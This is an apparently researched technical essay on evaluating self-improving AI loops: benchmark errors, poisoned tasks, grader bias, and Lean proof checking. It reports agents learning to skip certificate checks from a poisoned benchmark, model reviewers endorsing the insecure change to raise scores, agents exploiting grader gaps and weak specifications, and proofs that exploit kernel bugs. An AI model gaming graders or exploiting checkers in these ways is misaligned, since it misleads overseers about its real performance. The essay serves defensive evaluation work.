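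Keeping problems private limits contamination, but it doesn't prevent errors either, and it leaves fewer people who might notice them. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and all but twelve are private. At its release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, according to *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI published a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The change log in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of 350.

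Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose after the revision while rankings stayed broadly the same. This is mildly reassuring for a promotion decision, which depends on the difference between two versions' scores, not on either score alone. But models in a ranking are often far apart, while a candidate and its incumbent may differ by only a point or two, so a handful of wrong reference answers could reverse their order.

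An owner with limited time can start, as OpenAI did, by examining the tasks that a strong model keeps failing. This finds tests that reject correct work, but finding tests that accept wrong work requires a separate check, such as submitting deliberately broken solutions.

### Tasks that teach a bad habit

A task can have a correct answer and still be harmful. Roesner and Kohno built a poisoned benchmark from five programming tasks that a program could pass only by skipping certificate checks. Skipping them was reasonable for the test servers but unsafe almost anywhere else. An agent learned to do so from the benchmark, even though the benchmark came from outside the loop and the agent couldn't edit it.

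They tried this on three self-modifying agents. With one of them, Hyperagents, both runs on the poisoned tasks produced a final agent that wrote insecure code in all 30 of its solutions to ordinary held-out tasks. Both runs on otherwise identical clean tasks produced a final agent that wrote insecure code in none of its 30. Each set of 30 comes from one final agent making three attempts at each of ten tasks, so it is weaker evidence than 30 separate cases. The contrast was just as sharp with a second agent, the Self-Improving Coding Agent.

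The third, the Darwin Gödel Machine, was harder to poison. Its standard prompt discourages changes that suit only one benchmark, and the researchers had to rewrite that prompt before the attack worked. Even then, only one of three models went on to produce insecure code. The experiment shows that the attack is possible but gives little idea of how often it would succeed. The poisoned sets also contained only poisoned tasks, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few poisoned tasks among many good ones would have the same effect.

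Splitting the poisoned tasks into development and acceptance sets would not have helped, because the insecure versions of Hyperagents scored perfectly on them. Those versions would probably also have passed a clean acceptance set that checked only whether the code worked, since a program without the security check still fetches the page. The habit of leaving out the check persisted through further rounds on clean tasks, and through five rounds on a general security benchmark to which the researchers had added a relevant task. It disappeared only when they used tasks they had designed around this flaw.

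The owner therefore has to check what a system must do to pass each task and whether that would be acceptable in ordinary use. Automated review may miss the problem. The Self-Improving Coding Agent has a committee of three model reviewers, and in the runs with one model, all three endorsed the insecure change as a way to raise the score. Roesner and Kohno suggest supplementing any untrusted benchmark with internal tasks that test properties every update must preserve, such as security. For the coding agent, these would include tasks that insecure code fails even if it works.

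### The smallest gain a set can detect

Suppose the candidate and the incumbent attempt the same $n$ tasks. Let $d$ be the share of tasks on which exactly one of them succeeds, and let $\Delta$ be the candidate's true gain, which is its share of wins minus its share of losses. The result on a single task is +1, 0 or −1, with variance $d - \Delta^2$. This variance is close to $d$ when the gain is small, so the measured gain has a standard error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$.

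To pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, the measured gain has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For a candidate to manage this 80% of the time, its true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. The smallest gain that the test reliably detects is therefore

$$\Delta_{\min} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

| Tasks | Versions disagree on 5% | On 10% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
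| 100 | none | 8.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 500 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 2,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |

Halving the detectable gain takes four times as many tasks. The detectable gain also depends on how often the two systems disagree, so two comparisons on the same set can differ in sensitivity. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an example from video question answering, where a gain of 3.0 points was more informative than one of 3.5 points on the same number of questions because the systems compared for the 3.0-point gain disagreed less often.

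The entry "none" appears because a small set can produce too few disagreements for any result to pass. With 100 tasks and 5% disagreement, the versions will typically disagree on about five tasks. Even if the candidate wins all five, two equally good versions would produce a split that lopsided $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 6.25%, of the time, which isn't rare enough to pass. The smallest result that passes is six wins and no losses. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applies this to a comparison on 60 tasks, where six wins amount to 10 percentage points. A change that improved 5% of the tasks would pass only 7.9% of the time, and an 80% chance of passing would take 157 tasks. These figures assume the best case, in which the change never breaks a task. If it fixed 10% of tasks and broke 5%, the gain would still be 5 points, but the formula gives about 470 tasks.

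Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that a paired test needed fewer tasks than the formula for separate samples, by a median factor of 2.15. A candidate that differs from its incumbent by one instruction should usually agree with it more than two unrelated models agree with each other, so the reduction may be larger in a self-modification loop.

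Randomness in the agent reduces the benefit of pairing. If an agent solves a task half the time, it and an exact copy of it will get different results in half of their paired runs. Averaging several attempts per task reduces this noise, but it can't make up for a set with too few kinds of bug.

Broken and memorized tasks reduce a set's effective size. If both versions of the system always fail a task because its tests are wrong, or always pass it from memory, the task can't help distinguish them. If 40% of a 500-task set is like this, the set can distinguish the versions only as well as 300 good tasks would.

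If writing reference answers costs more than running the system, the owner can leave many tasks without them. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes a system in which people label only the items on which the old and new models differ. If the models disagree on 10% of 2,000 items, people label 200. This method suits classifiers, whose outputs either match or don't, but it is less useful for the coding agent, because two different patches can both be correct.

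### The price of fresh sets

All these figures apply to one comparison, while a loop makes many. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, calculate how large a test set has to be for every score in a series to be accurate. Their starting point is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any task distribution as long as the tasks are independent draws from it. For one version and $n$ tasks, the probability that the measured score is off by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. For $T$ versions, the probability that any of their scores is off by that much is at most $T$ times as large. Setting this equal to an allowed failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

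$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

Suppose the owner wants to score 100 versions to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence that all 100 scores are that accurate. Then $T = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$, so the owner needs $\ln(4000)/0.0008$, or about 10,400 tasks. A single version would need about 4,600. Scoring 100 times as many versions takes little more than twice as many tasks, because $T$ appears only inside the logarithm.

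This bargain is available only if someone fixes all 100 versions before seeing any results. Adaptive reuse breaks that condition, and the formula no longer gives the promised guarantee. The simplest remedy is a fresh set for every round. Each set still has to contain 10,400 tasks, since all 100 scores have to be right together, and the total becomes

$$\frac{T\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2} \approx 1.04 \text{ million tasks}$$

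At one hour per task, writing and checking that many would take an engineer about 520 years of full-time work. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and its makers reviewed 1,699 to get them. By the same formula, 500 tasks are enough to estimate one version's score to within about 6 points, or the scores of 100 versions fixed in advance to within about 9.

Hoeffding's inequality gives conservative estimates, and a loop needs to compare versions rather than score each one separately. Paired tests make this comparison with fewer tasks. If two versions disagree on 10% of tasks, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 2,000 tasks for one comparison. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across 100 rounds to 5% raises that to about 4,700 tasks a round, or 470,000 in all. That is less than half the earlier total, but the number still grows with every round, and few owners could supply that many tasks.

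Used-up test sets still have some value. In the scheme that Hubis and colleagues propose, developers receive them as development data, so the coding agent could study last month's acceptance tasks once new ones had replaced them. Their calculation also assumes that the task distribution stays the same, but the distribution of real bug reports will change before long. A later set may be harder, so the incumbent and the candidate both have to be tested on every new set.

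Most loops use a few hundred or a few thousand protected tasks and go through dozens of rounds. Their owners reuse the same set across rounds because new tasks are expensive.

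## Choosing a grader that does not share the system's errors

Testing on fresh tasks can't remove the bias of a grader that favors what the system has learned to produce. Suppose a reviewing model grades the coding agent's patches and tends to approve any patch with a confident explanatory comment. After enough rounds, the agent attaches such a comment to everything it submits. If the owner then tests it on 10,000 bugs it has never seen, using the same grader, the score rises on those bugs too. The large sample reduces random error but not the grader's bias, so the owner becomes more confident in an inflated score.

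### How much of the bias reaches the audit

Chen and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Let $u(c)$ be the true performance of a version $c$. The *development judge* is the grader whose scores steer the loop, and it gives that version the score

$$r(c) = u(c) + b(c) + \varepsilon(c)$$

where $b$ is the judge's systematic bias and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The *audit grader*, which scores the protected tasks, gives

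$$a(c) = u(c) + \lambda\, b(c) + \xi(c)$$

where $\xi$ is the rest of its error. The coefficient $\lambda$ is the share of the judge's bias that the audit grader has in common. It is 0 if the audit grader's errors are unrelated to that bias, and 1 if the owner uses the same judge in the same way for both jobs.

To get the audited gain, subtract the starting version's audit score from the final version's. If $\xi$ averages zero for every version the loop might select, it drops out of the expected difference, which leaves

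$$\text{audited gain} - \text{true gain} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[b(\text{final}) - b(\text{start})\right]$$

Suppose the coding agent's patches improve by 2 points, while its new comments increase the development judge's bias by 10. The development judge's score then rises by 12 points. The score from an audit grader with $\lambda = 0.5$ rises by 7, which overstates the true gain by 5. If the patches had become 3 points worse instead, the audit grader's score would still rise by 2.

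When comparing two versions of a system, a grader's bias matters only if it grows from one version to the next. A grader that scores both versions 10 points too high still measures the difference between them correctly. But in a self-modification loop, the answers change to suit the grader, so its accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy in the loop.

To estimate $\lambda$, the owner needs a third grader, a reference whose errors are unrelated to the development judge's bias. Chen and colleagues suggest a program that tests directly for the property in question, a panel of experts whose rate of agreement is known, or a set of labeled answers that stays the same throughout. The owner saves the outputs of the starting and final versions on the same tasks, has all three graders score them, and calculates

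$$\lambda \approx \frac{\text{audited gain} - \text{reference gain}}{\text{development gain} - \text{reference gain}}$$

In the example this is $(7-2)/(12-2) = 0.5$. When the bias has barely grown, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate is mostly noise. The outputs also have to come from the system after the loop has run, because its earlier answers may contain few of the mistakes that the loop learns to exploit.

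No kind of grader has a fixed $\lambda$. Even the same model can share less of the bias when it gets a different prompt or task. But each kind tends to pick up shared errors in its own way:

| Grader | How it comes to share the system's errors | What can serve as a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Test program | The loop finds a case that the program's checks leave out | A program written separately from the same specification |
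| Reference answers | One program or model supplies the answers for both selection and audit | Answers that experts derive from scratch for a sample |
| Model judge | It learned from similar data, or rewards answers that look plausible | Exact answers or executable tests |
| Expert panel | The loop learns to produce work that persuades people | Later outcomes, or executable tests of whatever can be tested |

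### Test programs and reference answers

Confident comments don't sway a grader that is an ordinary program, but a self-improvement loop can still exploit gaps in what the program checks. In the robotics study where skills kept passing their tests, the program checked whether the robot had reached an object by using a spherical boundary around the object. Chen and colleagues report that the agent learned to stop exactly on the surface of the sphere.

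Liang and colleagues took their answer key from a single accepted program, and it had gaps too. A generated test earned credit when a faulty program's output differed from the key's. The researchers used half of the faulty programs to select tests and the other half to score them, then swapped the halves. Each scoring step therefore used faulty programs that had not been used to select the tests, but selection and scoring used the same answer key, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$.

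Across two models and two groups of tasks, the single key overstated the gain from mutating tests by 9.5 to 14.9 percentage points, compared with the gain that remained after the other accepted programs checked the same tests. On the 142 tasks used to develop the method, gains of 10.6 and 13.4 points fell to 0.0 and −1.5 after that check. The check also changed which method looked better. After it, asking the model for new tests beat mutating its old ones by 6 to 19 points, with the same number of candidates.

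Most of this inflation is easy to remove. Adding a second accepted program reduced the apparent gains to about 4 points, and using three reduced them to between 1.1 and 2.4. To keep the checking programs independent, Liang and colleagues ran them only after freezing the selection of tests, and didn't replace any test that failed the check. If the loop received the disagreements as feedback and could retry, it would start selecting for inputs on which all the programs make the same mistake.

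An owner who discards every test on which programs disagree will lose some good ones, probably including some of the hardest. The two human reviewers both judged an estimated 3.6% of the disputed inputs to be valid, and a few disputes disappeared once the programs had more time or memory.

### Model judges

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports the self-play experiment mentioned earlier, in which a judge's pass rate rose while accuracy stayed at 20%. A small Qwen3 model solved grade-school math problems and trained on its own verdicts, while an exact-match check against the known answers was kept out of the training loop. When Zhou rewarded the model for exact matches instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's pass rate did not become more inflated, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

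Zhou also had other models grade the answers from before and after training. The study's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, with the hidden check as the reference, imply the rough values of $\lambda$ below, which the study doesn't calculate itself. These values come from one training run, in which true accuracy stayed at about 20%.

| Grader | Accepted before training | Accepted after training | Approximate $\lambda$ |
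|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 72% | 92% | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 85% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81% | 93% | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 58% | 0.3 |
| Panel of three families, all of which must accept | 50% | 57% | 0.4 |

A larger judge from the same family gave little protection. Llama has the lowest $\lambda$, but after training it accepted 65% of the right answers and 57% of the wrong ones, so it barely distinguished them. The owner needs a grader that is both independent and accurate, and $\lambda$ measures only independence. Adding judges from two more families hardly helped, since the strict panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

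Zhou argues that a judge without an answer key scores how plausible an answer looks, and that training makes wrong answers look more plausible to all such judges at once. The most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. Telling the judge to recompute the solution left it accepting 72% of wrong answers, whereas making it commit first cut this to 1.2%. A wrong answer then passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake, so the false acceptance rate can't exceed the judge's own error rate, about 7% here.

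That remedy works for math problems with a single short answer. It won't carry over directly to the coding agent, because two correct patches can look completely different. Zhou's main setting is also close to a worst case. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low, and a judge can overstate accuracy by no more than the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason step by step, it got 84% right before training, and the gap between the judge's score and the true accuracy after training was only about 9 points.

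Many owners use a panel of judges and treat agreement as strong evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much a panel's votes are worth. They marked each judge's errors on a trusted set of labeled examples and calculated $\bar\rho$, the average correlation between the errors of two judges. A panel of $n$ judges then carries about as much statistical information as

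$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, and an average correlation of 0.21. That makes it worth about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same sort would never bring the figure above $1/\bar\rho$, or about five.

The more accurate judges did not make errors that were more independent of each other. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and averaged 92% accuracy, but their error correlation was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Adding five weaker open-model judges to a panel of six frontier judges doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges, but the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time,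 versus 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

These correlations come from answers that nobody had optimized against the judges. A loop selects for outputs that its judge wrongly accepts, so the overlap in errors on its final outputs could be much larger. An owner can use the same method in a loop, but has to draw the trusted examples from recent candidates.

Using a different kind of model as the grader may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and decision models, a different class of judge. Its data couldn't separate possible causes such as shared training and overly literal reading of the scoring guide.

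Shared errors can also lead a grader to reject a good candidate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used the strongest model from each provider as a judge and treated its answers as the answer key. The judges overrated weaker models, especially their own provider's, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves. A loop that depends on such a judge may start rejecting improvements once its agent becomes more accurate than the judge.

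### Expert panels

Experts can recognize good work that no program can check, but a loop can also learn to persuade them. Zhou cites earlier research in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people evaluating them. The experts who audit the result should therefore be different from those whose ratings guided the loop, and they shouldn't know which version produced each output.

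Experts, like models, can agree because they share an error. In Liang and colleagues' study, two reviewers separately judged whether each input was valid, without knowing where it came from, and agreed in 98% of cases. Both were doctoral students in software engineering, and the researchers acknowledge that the two may share training and habits of interpretation. Later outcomes, such as whether a fixed bug returns, can expose an error that all the experts made.

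### When the loop writes its own grader

Sometimes there is no grader to start with. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that carry out tasks such as reorganizing folders, where success depends on the final state of the files. The system reads the instructions, invents correct and incorrect end states, and writes a program to tell them apart. It freezes that program while another part of the system searches for better ways to do the task. The benchmark's hand-written checker stays outside the search and can serve as the reference.

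The 30 grading programs agreed with the external checker on all 141 invented end states. On 122 distinct end states that agents later produced, the programs and the checker agreed on 113 (93%). The agreement on the invented states is weaker evidence because Claude wrote both those states and the grading programs.

After the search, the internal graders accepted the results of 21 of the 30 tasks done by GLM-5.2, the weaker of two agents, and 18 of those 21 passed the external check. Comparing the versions before and after the search gives a different picture of the graders:

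| Agent | Internal passes, before and after | External passes, before and after | Internal gain | External gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 8 → 21 | 6 → 18 | 13 tasks | 12 tasks |
| Claude | 24 → 30 | 27 → 30 | 6 tasks | 3 tasks |

For GLM-5.2, the three false acceptances inflated the gain by only one task, because there were already two at the start. For Claude, the graders made no false acceptances but overstated the gain by three tasks, or 10 percentage points, because they had wrongly rejected three correct results from the starting version. An owner who counts only false acceptances would miss this larger error. These figures show how the error can arise, but each agent was run only once, so its usual size is unknown.

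The system can also repair a grader between rounds of search. One task required placeholder files in eight empty folders, but the grading program checked only five, and GLM-5.2 left out the other three. The system compared this result with a correct one by Claude, turned the differences into new test cases, and added the missing folders to the program's checks. It adopts a revised program only if it keeps every earlier verdict on the test cases, accepts the correct result, and rejects the known bad ones. This process fixed all three graders that had accepted bad results.

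The external checker had to find those three bad results first, and it also determined which graders were good enough to use. Li and colleagues considered flagging any accepted result that differed from Claude's, which would need no external checker. This rule would have caught all three errors but also flagged 10 of the 18 correct results. Their experiments therefore support having a system write its own grader when an independent one is available to correct it.

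### Graders that change during the loop

VeriEvolve revises its graders to fix errors, but a loop can also keep improving its grader alongside the agent. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* because fixed benchmarks become too easy or agents learn to exploit them. Some tasks, such as writing scientific papers, have no benchmark, but datasets of human decisions exist for testing paper reviewers. A loop could use those data to improve a reviewer, then use the reviewer to improve a writer.

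Their system divides the search into periods and freezes the grader within each one. Meanwhile, it develops challengers and tests them on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with objective or human labels. At the end of the period, a challenger replaces the grader only if it does better on the anchor. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old grader. It keeps the agents' outputs and has the new grader score them when the search needs them again.

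The anchor limits how much worse a new grader can be than the one it replaces. If every estimated score is within $\eta$ of the grader's true score on the anchor, and the new grader has the highest estimate, then its true score is at most $2\eta$ below the old grader's. In the worst case, the estimate was $\eta$ too high for the new grader and $\eta$ too low for the old one. With an error of 3 points, a replacement could be up to 6 points worse.

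On DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, the system's coding agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed grader. The benchmark's own tests produced both figures, so the evolved code reviewer couldn't inflate them. The evidence is weaker where model judges score the result. The evolved proof writer averaged 4.33 out of 7 and an existing system averaged 4.07, but the panel of judges included the evolved grader. Without that grader, the averages were 4.03 for the evolved proof writer and 4.08 for the existing system.

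The paper writer's advantage is better supported. Average acceptance still rises from about 26% to 42% without the system's own reviewer on the panel. But the three remaining reviewers accepted 2%, 43% and 81% of the same writer's papers, and no human reviewer saw any of the papers. The panel may rank the writers correctly, but it gives little evidence of whether the papers are good.

Iacob and colleagues also found that the reviewer from the fixed-grader search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. To fix this, they rewarded later reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and was right about 80% of the anchor papers. Equal rates would be correct only if the two kinds of paper were equally good, which nobody had checked.

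Chen and colleagues point out that the anchor makes successive graders comparable but not the outputs they grade. Suppose the coding agent's log shows a score of 60 before a change of grader and 71 afterwards. The owner can freeze both versions and have both graders score each one:

| Version | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60 | 68 |
| After the change | 63 | 71 |

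The agent gained 3 points under either grader, and the other 8 came from the new grader's leniency. If the outputs were saved, this comparison requires only the extra grading. If the graders rank the versions differently, the owner needs a fixed reference to decide which version is better. Even if the rankings match, the graders may share a bias, especially if the new one is an edited copy of the old one. Chen and colleagues therefore call for scores on a fixed reference before and after every such change, along with a record of what changed, why, and who authorized it.

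## Evaluations checked by formal proof

A program that checks mathematical proofs shares few errors with the system it grades. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. But it can grade only whether a proof establishes a particular formal statement.

### How a proof checker grades

Much of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language for writing both code and proofs. Lean's *kernel*, a small program, checks each step of a proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that Lean's other parts help people write proofs, but the kernel's check determines whether a proof is valid.

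To use a proof checker as a grader, the owner writes a formal statement and keeps it fixed. The candidate submits a proof of the statement, which the checker accepts or rejects. Nobody has to trust the candidate or know how it found the proof.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) graded five AI models in this way on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. There was no answer key, so a model had to produce a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none.

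### Why retries don't weaken a proof

When a loop tests candidates on a sample of tasks, each new candidate is another chance for a lucky score. A sound proof checker never accepts a proof of a false statement, so the chance of a false acceptance stays at zero no matter how many attempts the loop makes.

Detailed feedback from the verifier does no harm either. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, tested this with a search program that repairs small logical formulas. The largest formulas had eight true-or-false inputs, and the verifier compared each proposed repair with the target on all 256 combinations. One version of the program received only the result that a repair had failed. The other also received an input on which it failed, and skipped any later repair that would fail on the same input. With the widest editing permissions, this cut the average number of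 verifier calls from 1,094 to about 10, and both versions found the same correct repairs. A hidden test sample would soon lose its value if the grader revealed failing cases like this, because a repair could fit those cases and still be wrong on inputs outside the sample. This verifier checks every input, so it would reject such a repair.

This protection covers the proven statement but not a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts with larger budgets, and it settled three more conjectures. It proved one of them, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, in one of three attempts. The two failures don't make that proof less valid, but the researchers kept the extra results out of the benchmark score because a success rate depends on how many attempts a model gets.

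A loop that promotes agents usually compares their success rates. RSI-Bench's *Formal Maths*, for example, scores a submission by the share of hidden theorems it proves. Even if every verdict is correct, the theorems are only a sample, and a loop that keeps whichever version scores higher will adapt to them, as it would to any reused test. Lu likewise treats choosing a successor as a separate problem that needs its own limit on errors and its own evidence that a better score carries over to deployment.

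Retries also make it more likely that a flaw in the checker or the statement will be exploited. If each submission has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting the flaw, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent submissions does so is about 63%. A loop that selects for acceptance may exploit it much sooner.

### What has to stay outside the update boundary

The verdict depends on the statement, the definitions it uses, the permitted *axioms* (statements the checker accepts without proof), the checker, and the code that runs the checker. If the loop can change any of these, it can get a worthless proof accepted.

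Adamczewski and Bloom used Comparator, a program that Lean's developers designed to check proofs from submitters who might try to cheat. The model worked in one isolated container and Comparator ran in another, with a clean copy of Lean. Only the text of the proof passed between them.

| What the verdict depends on | How a submission could subvert it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | It proves a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture | The statement has to be identical to the trusted copy |
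| Definitions | It redefines a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial | Every definition the statement depends on has to match too |
| Axioms | It assumes the conjecture, or leaves a placeholder for the proof | Comparator permits only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Checker | It switches off the kernel's checks during compilation | The kernel rechecks the whole proof from scratch |
| Code that runs the checker | It runs a program during compilation that alters the verdict | Compilation happens in a sandbox, and the verdict is computed outside it |

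*AXLE* (2026), which describes a cloud service for Lean, warns that a file can compile without proving the intended statement, because Lean lets users define their own commands and axioms. The service's faster check restricts the axioms but doesn't recheck everything from scratch, which the paper justifies by saying that AI-written proofs rarely exploit this gap. That may be reasonable for ordinary use, but a self-improvement loop keeps whatever the check accepts, so a rare exploit can become common.

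Such exploits have already occurred. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success without a properly checked proof. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug.

### Checking the checker

Owners can run a second, independently written kernel on the same proof. *Lean4Lean* (2026) presents one that runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. A disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug that running either one alone would miss, according to a June presentation from Lean (2026).

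Lean's release note of July 22, 2026 describes a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug allowed a malicious file to get any theorem accepted, even a false one, but only if the file's code ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator prevents that, so the bug didn't affect it.

Six days later, another release note from Lean reported a bug that could be exploited even through Comparator. The independent kernel nanoda didn't have this bug but had recently had a different one. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug in Lean's kernel, showed that a single proof could exploit both. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the fault was in the code of Lean's kernel, not in Lean's underlying theory.

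A second kernel therefore protects well against accidental errors, which two separately written programs are unlikely to share. It protects less well against a proposer that can study both programs and look for a proof that exploits a different bug in each. Both bugs now have fixes, and an owner who saves every accepted proof can recheck them all whenever a new fix comes out.

### A sorting routine that returns an empty list

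Even a perfect checker can accept useless work if the statement is too weak. Suppose the owner asks the coding agent for a routine that sorts a list of whole numbers, but requires only that the output be ordered. For an output $y_1, \dots, y_m$, this means $y_i \le y_j$ whenever $i < j$.

The agent submits a routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list contains no pair of numbers, so no pair is out of order, and the proof is very short. The checker is right to accept it, because the routine does exactly what the statement requires. The owner can then add requirements one at a time. For the input [3, 1, 1], they work as follows:

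| Requirements on the output | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| Ordered | [ ] |
| Ordered, same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Ordered, same length, same set of values | [1, 3, 3] |
| Ordered, each value appears as often as in the input | None: only [1, 1, 3] passes |

The last version requires the output to be a *permutation* of the input, meaning the same items in a possibly different order. *Djinnlang* (2026), which presents a programming language built around formal specifications, defines sorting this way. This definition still sets no limit on running time. A routine that tries every ordering until it finds the sorted one satisfies it, even though a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion orderings.

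Models that write their own specifications can leave much larger gaps. In an example from *VeriContest* (2026), the task was to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program, but the specification it proved the program met required only that the output contain two entries. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification but failed to complete the proof. A loop that counted successful proofs would score the nearly empty specification higher, so the owner shouldn't let the candidate write the specification that decides its promotion.

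An owner can test a specification before using it. The method in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) first checks that the specification accepts known correct outputs. It then searches random outputs and slightly altered copies of the correct ones for a wrong output that the specification accepts. A search like this would probably find the empty list at once, but it can't guarantee that the specification has no other gaps.

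### Formal statements that miss the informal claim

Published benchmarks have the same problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. Their automated checks raised 4,833 warnings and established 398 definite faults, such as statements that are false or have contradictory assumptions. These counts aren't error rates, because some versions are copies of others and a single statement can trigger several warnings. Half of the definite faults come from one benchmark's use of axioms.

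Some of the faults come from Lean's rules for arithmetic. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, and it also defines division by zero as 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore look right but mean something else in Lean.

Faulty statements can distort scores in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two models 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written, and the models solved none. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. An error can also make a problem easier. An AI system called Aristotle solved Erdős problem 124 by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the error in the statement until Aristotle found an easy proof.

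For a promotion decision, statements that are too weak are more dangerous than impossible ones. Neither the incumbent nor the candidate can prove an impossible statement, so it only wastes a task. But if a statement is too weak, the version that is better at finding loopholes can score higher.

Automated review helps find mismatches but can't settle whether a statement has one. On a set of problems with known answers, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. People therefore have to read the statements. For FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the 68 statements came from a public library. An automated pipeline drafted the other 18, and Bloom reviewed those himself. Reading a statement usually takes far less work than checking a long proof. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes the same division of labor. Its authors reviewed the statements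 and left the individual proof steps to the kernel.

### From the Gödel machine to machine-checked outputs

Schmidhuber's 2003 paper *Gödel Machines* proposes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and its *utility function*, a formal measure of what it is supposed to achieve. Part of the code is a proof searcher, which looks for a rewrite and a proof that the rewrite is useful.

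To show that a rewrite is "useful," the machine must also prove that it wouldn't do better to keep searching for another one, as *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) explains.

The machine may replace any of its own code, including the proof searcher, but the old code must prove that a change is useful before the new code takes over. A valid proof can still justify a harmful change if the axioms describe the world incorrectly or the utility function leaves out something the owner cares about.

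The main practical obstacle is finding such proofs. The coding agent would need axioms about next month's bug reports to prove that a new line in its instructions is useful, and nobody can write those axioms. The Darwin, Mendel and Red Queen Gödel Machines are named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but they evaluate changes by test results instead of proofs.

Current systems mostly prove a more modest claim, that one particular output meets its specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. Verus and Dafny automate more of the proof than Lean does. Newer models may well do better, since the success rate on a related Dafny task had risen from 68%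 to 96% in a year. The researchers also inspected a random sample of the specifications they had translated between languages and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy.

A proof of this kind covers every possible input to the program, which ordinary tests can't do. It doesn't show that the agent that wrote the program will do better on its next task, which has to be shown before the agent is promoted.

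### A gate checked on all of its inputs

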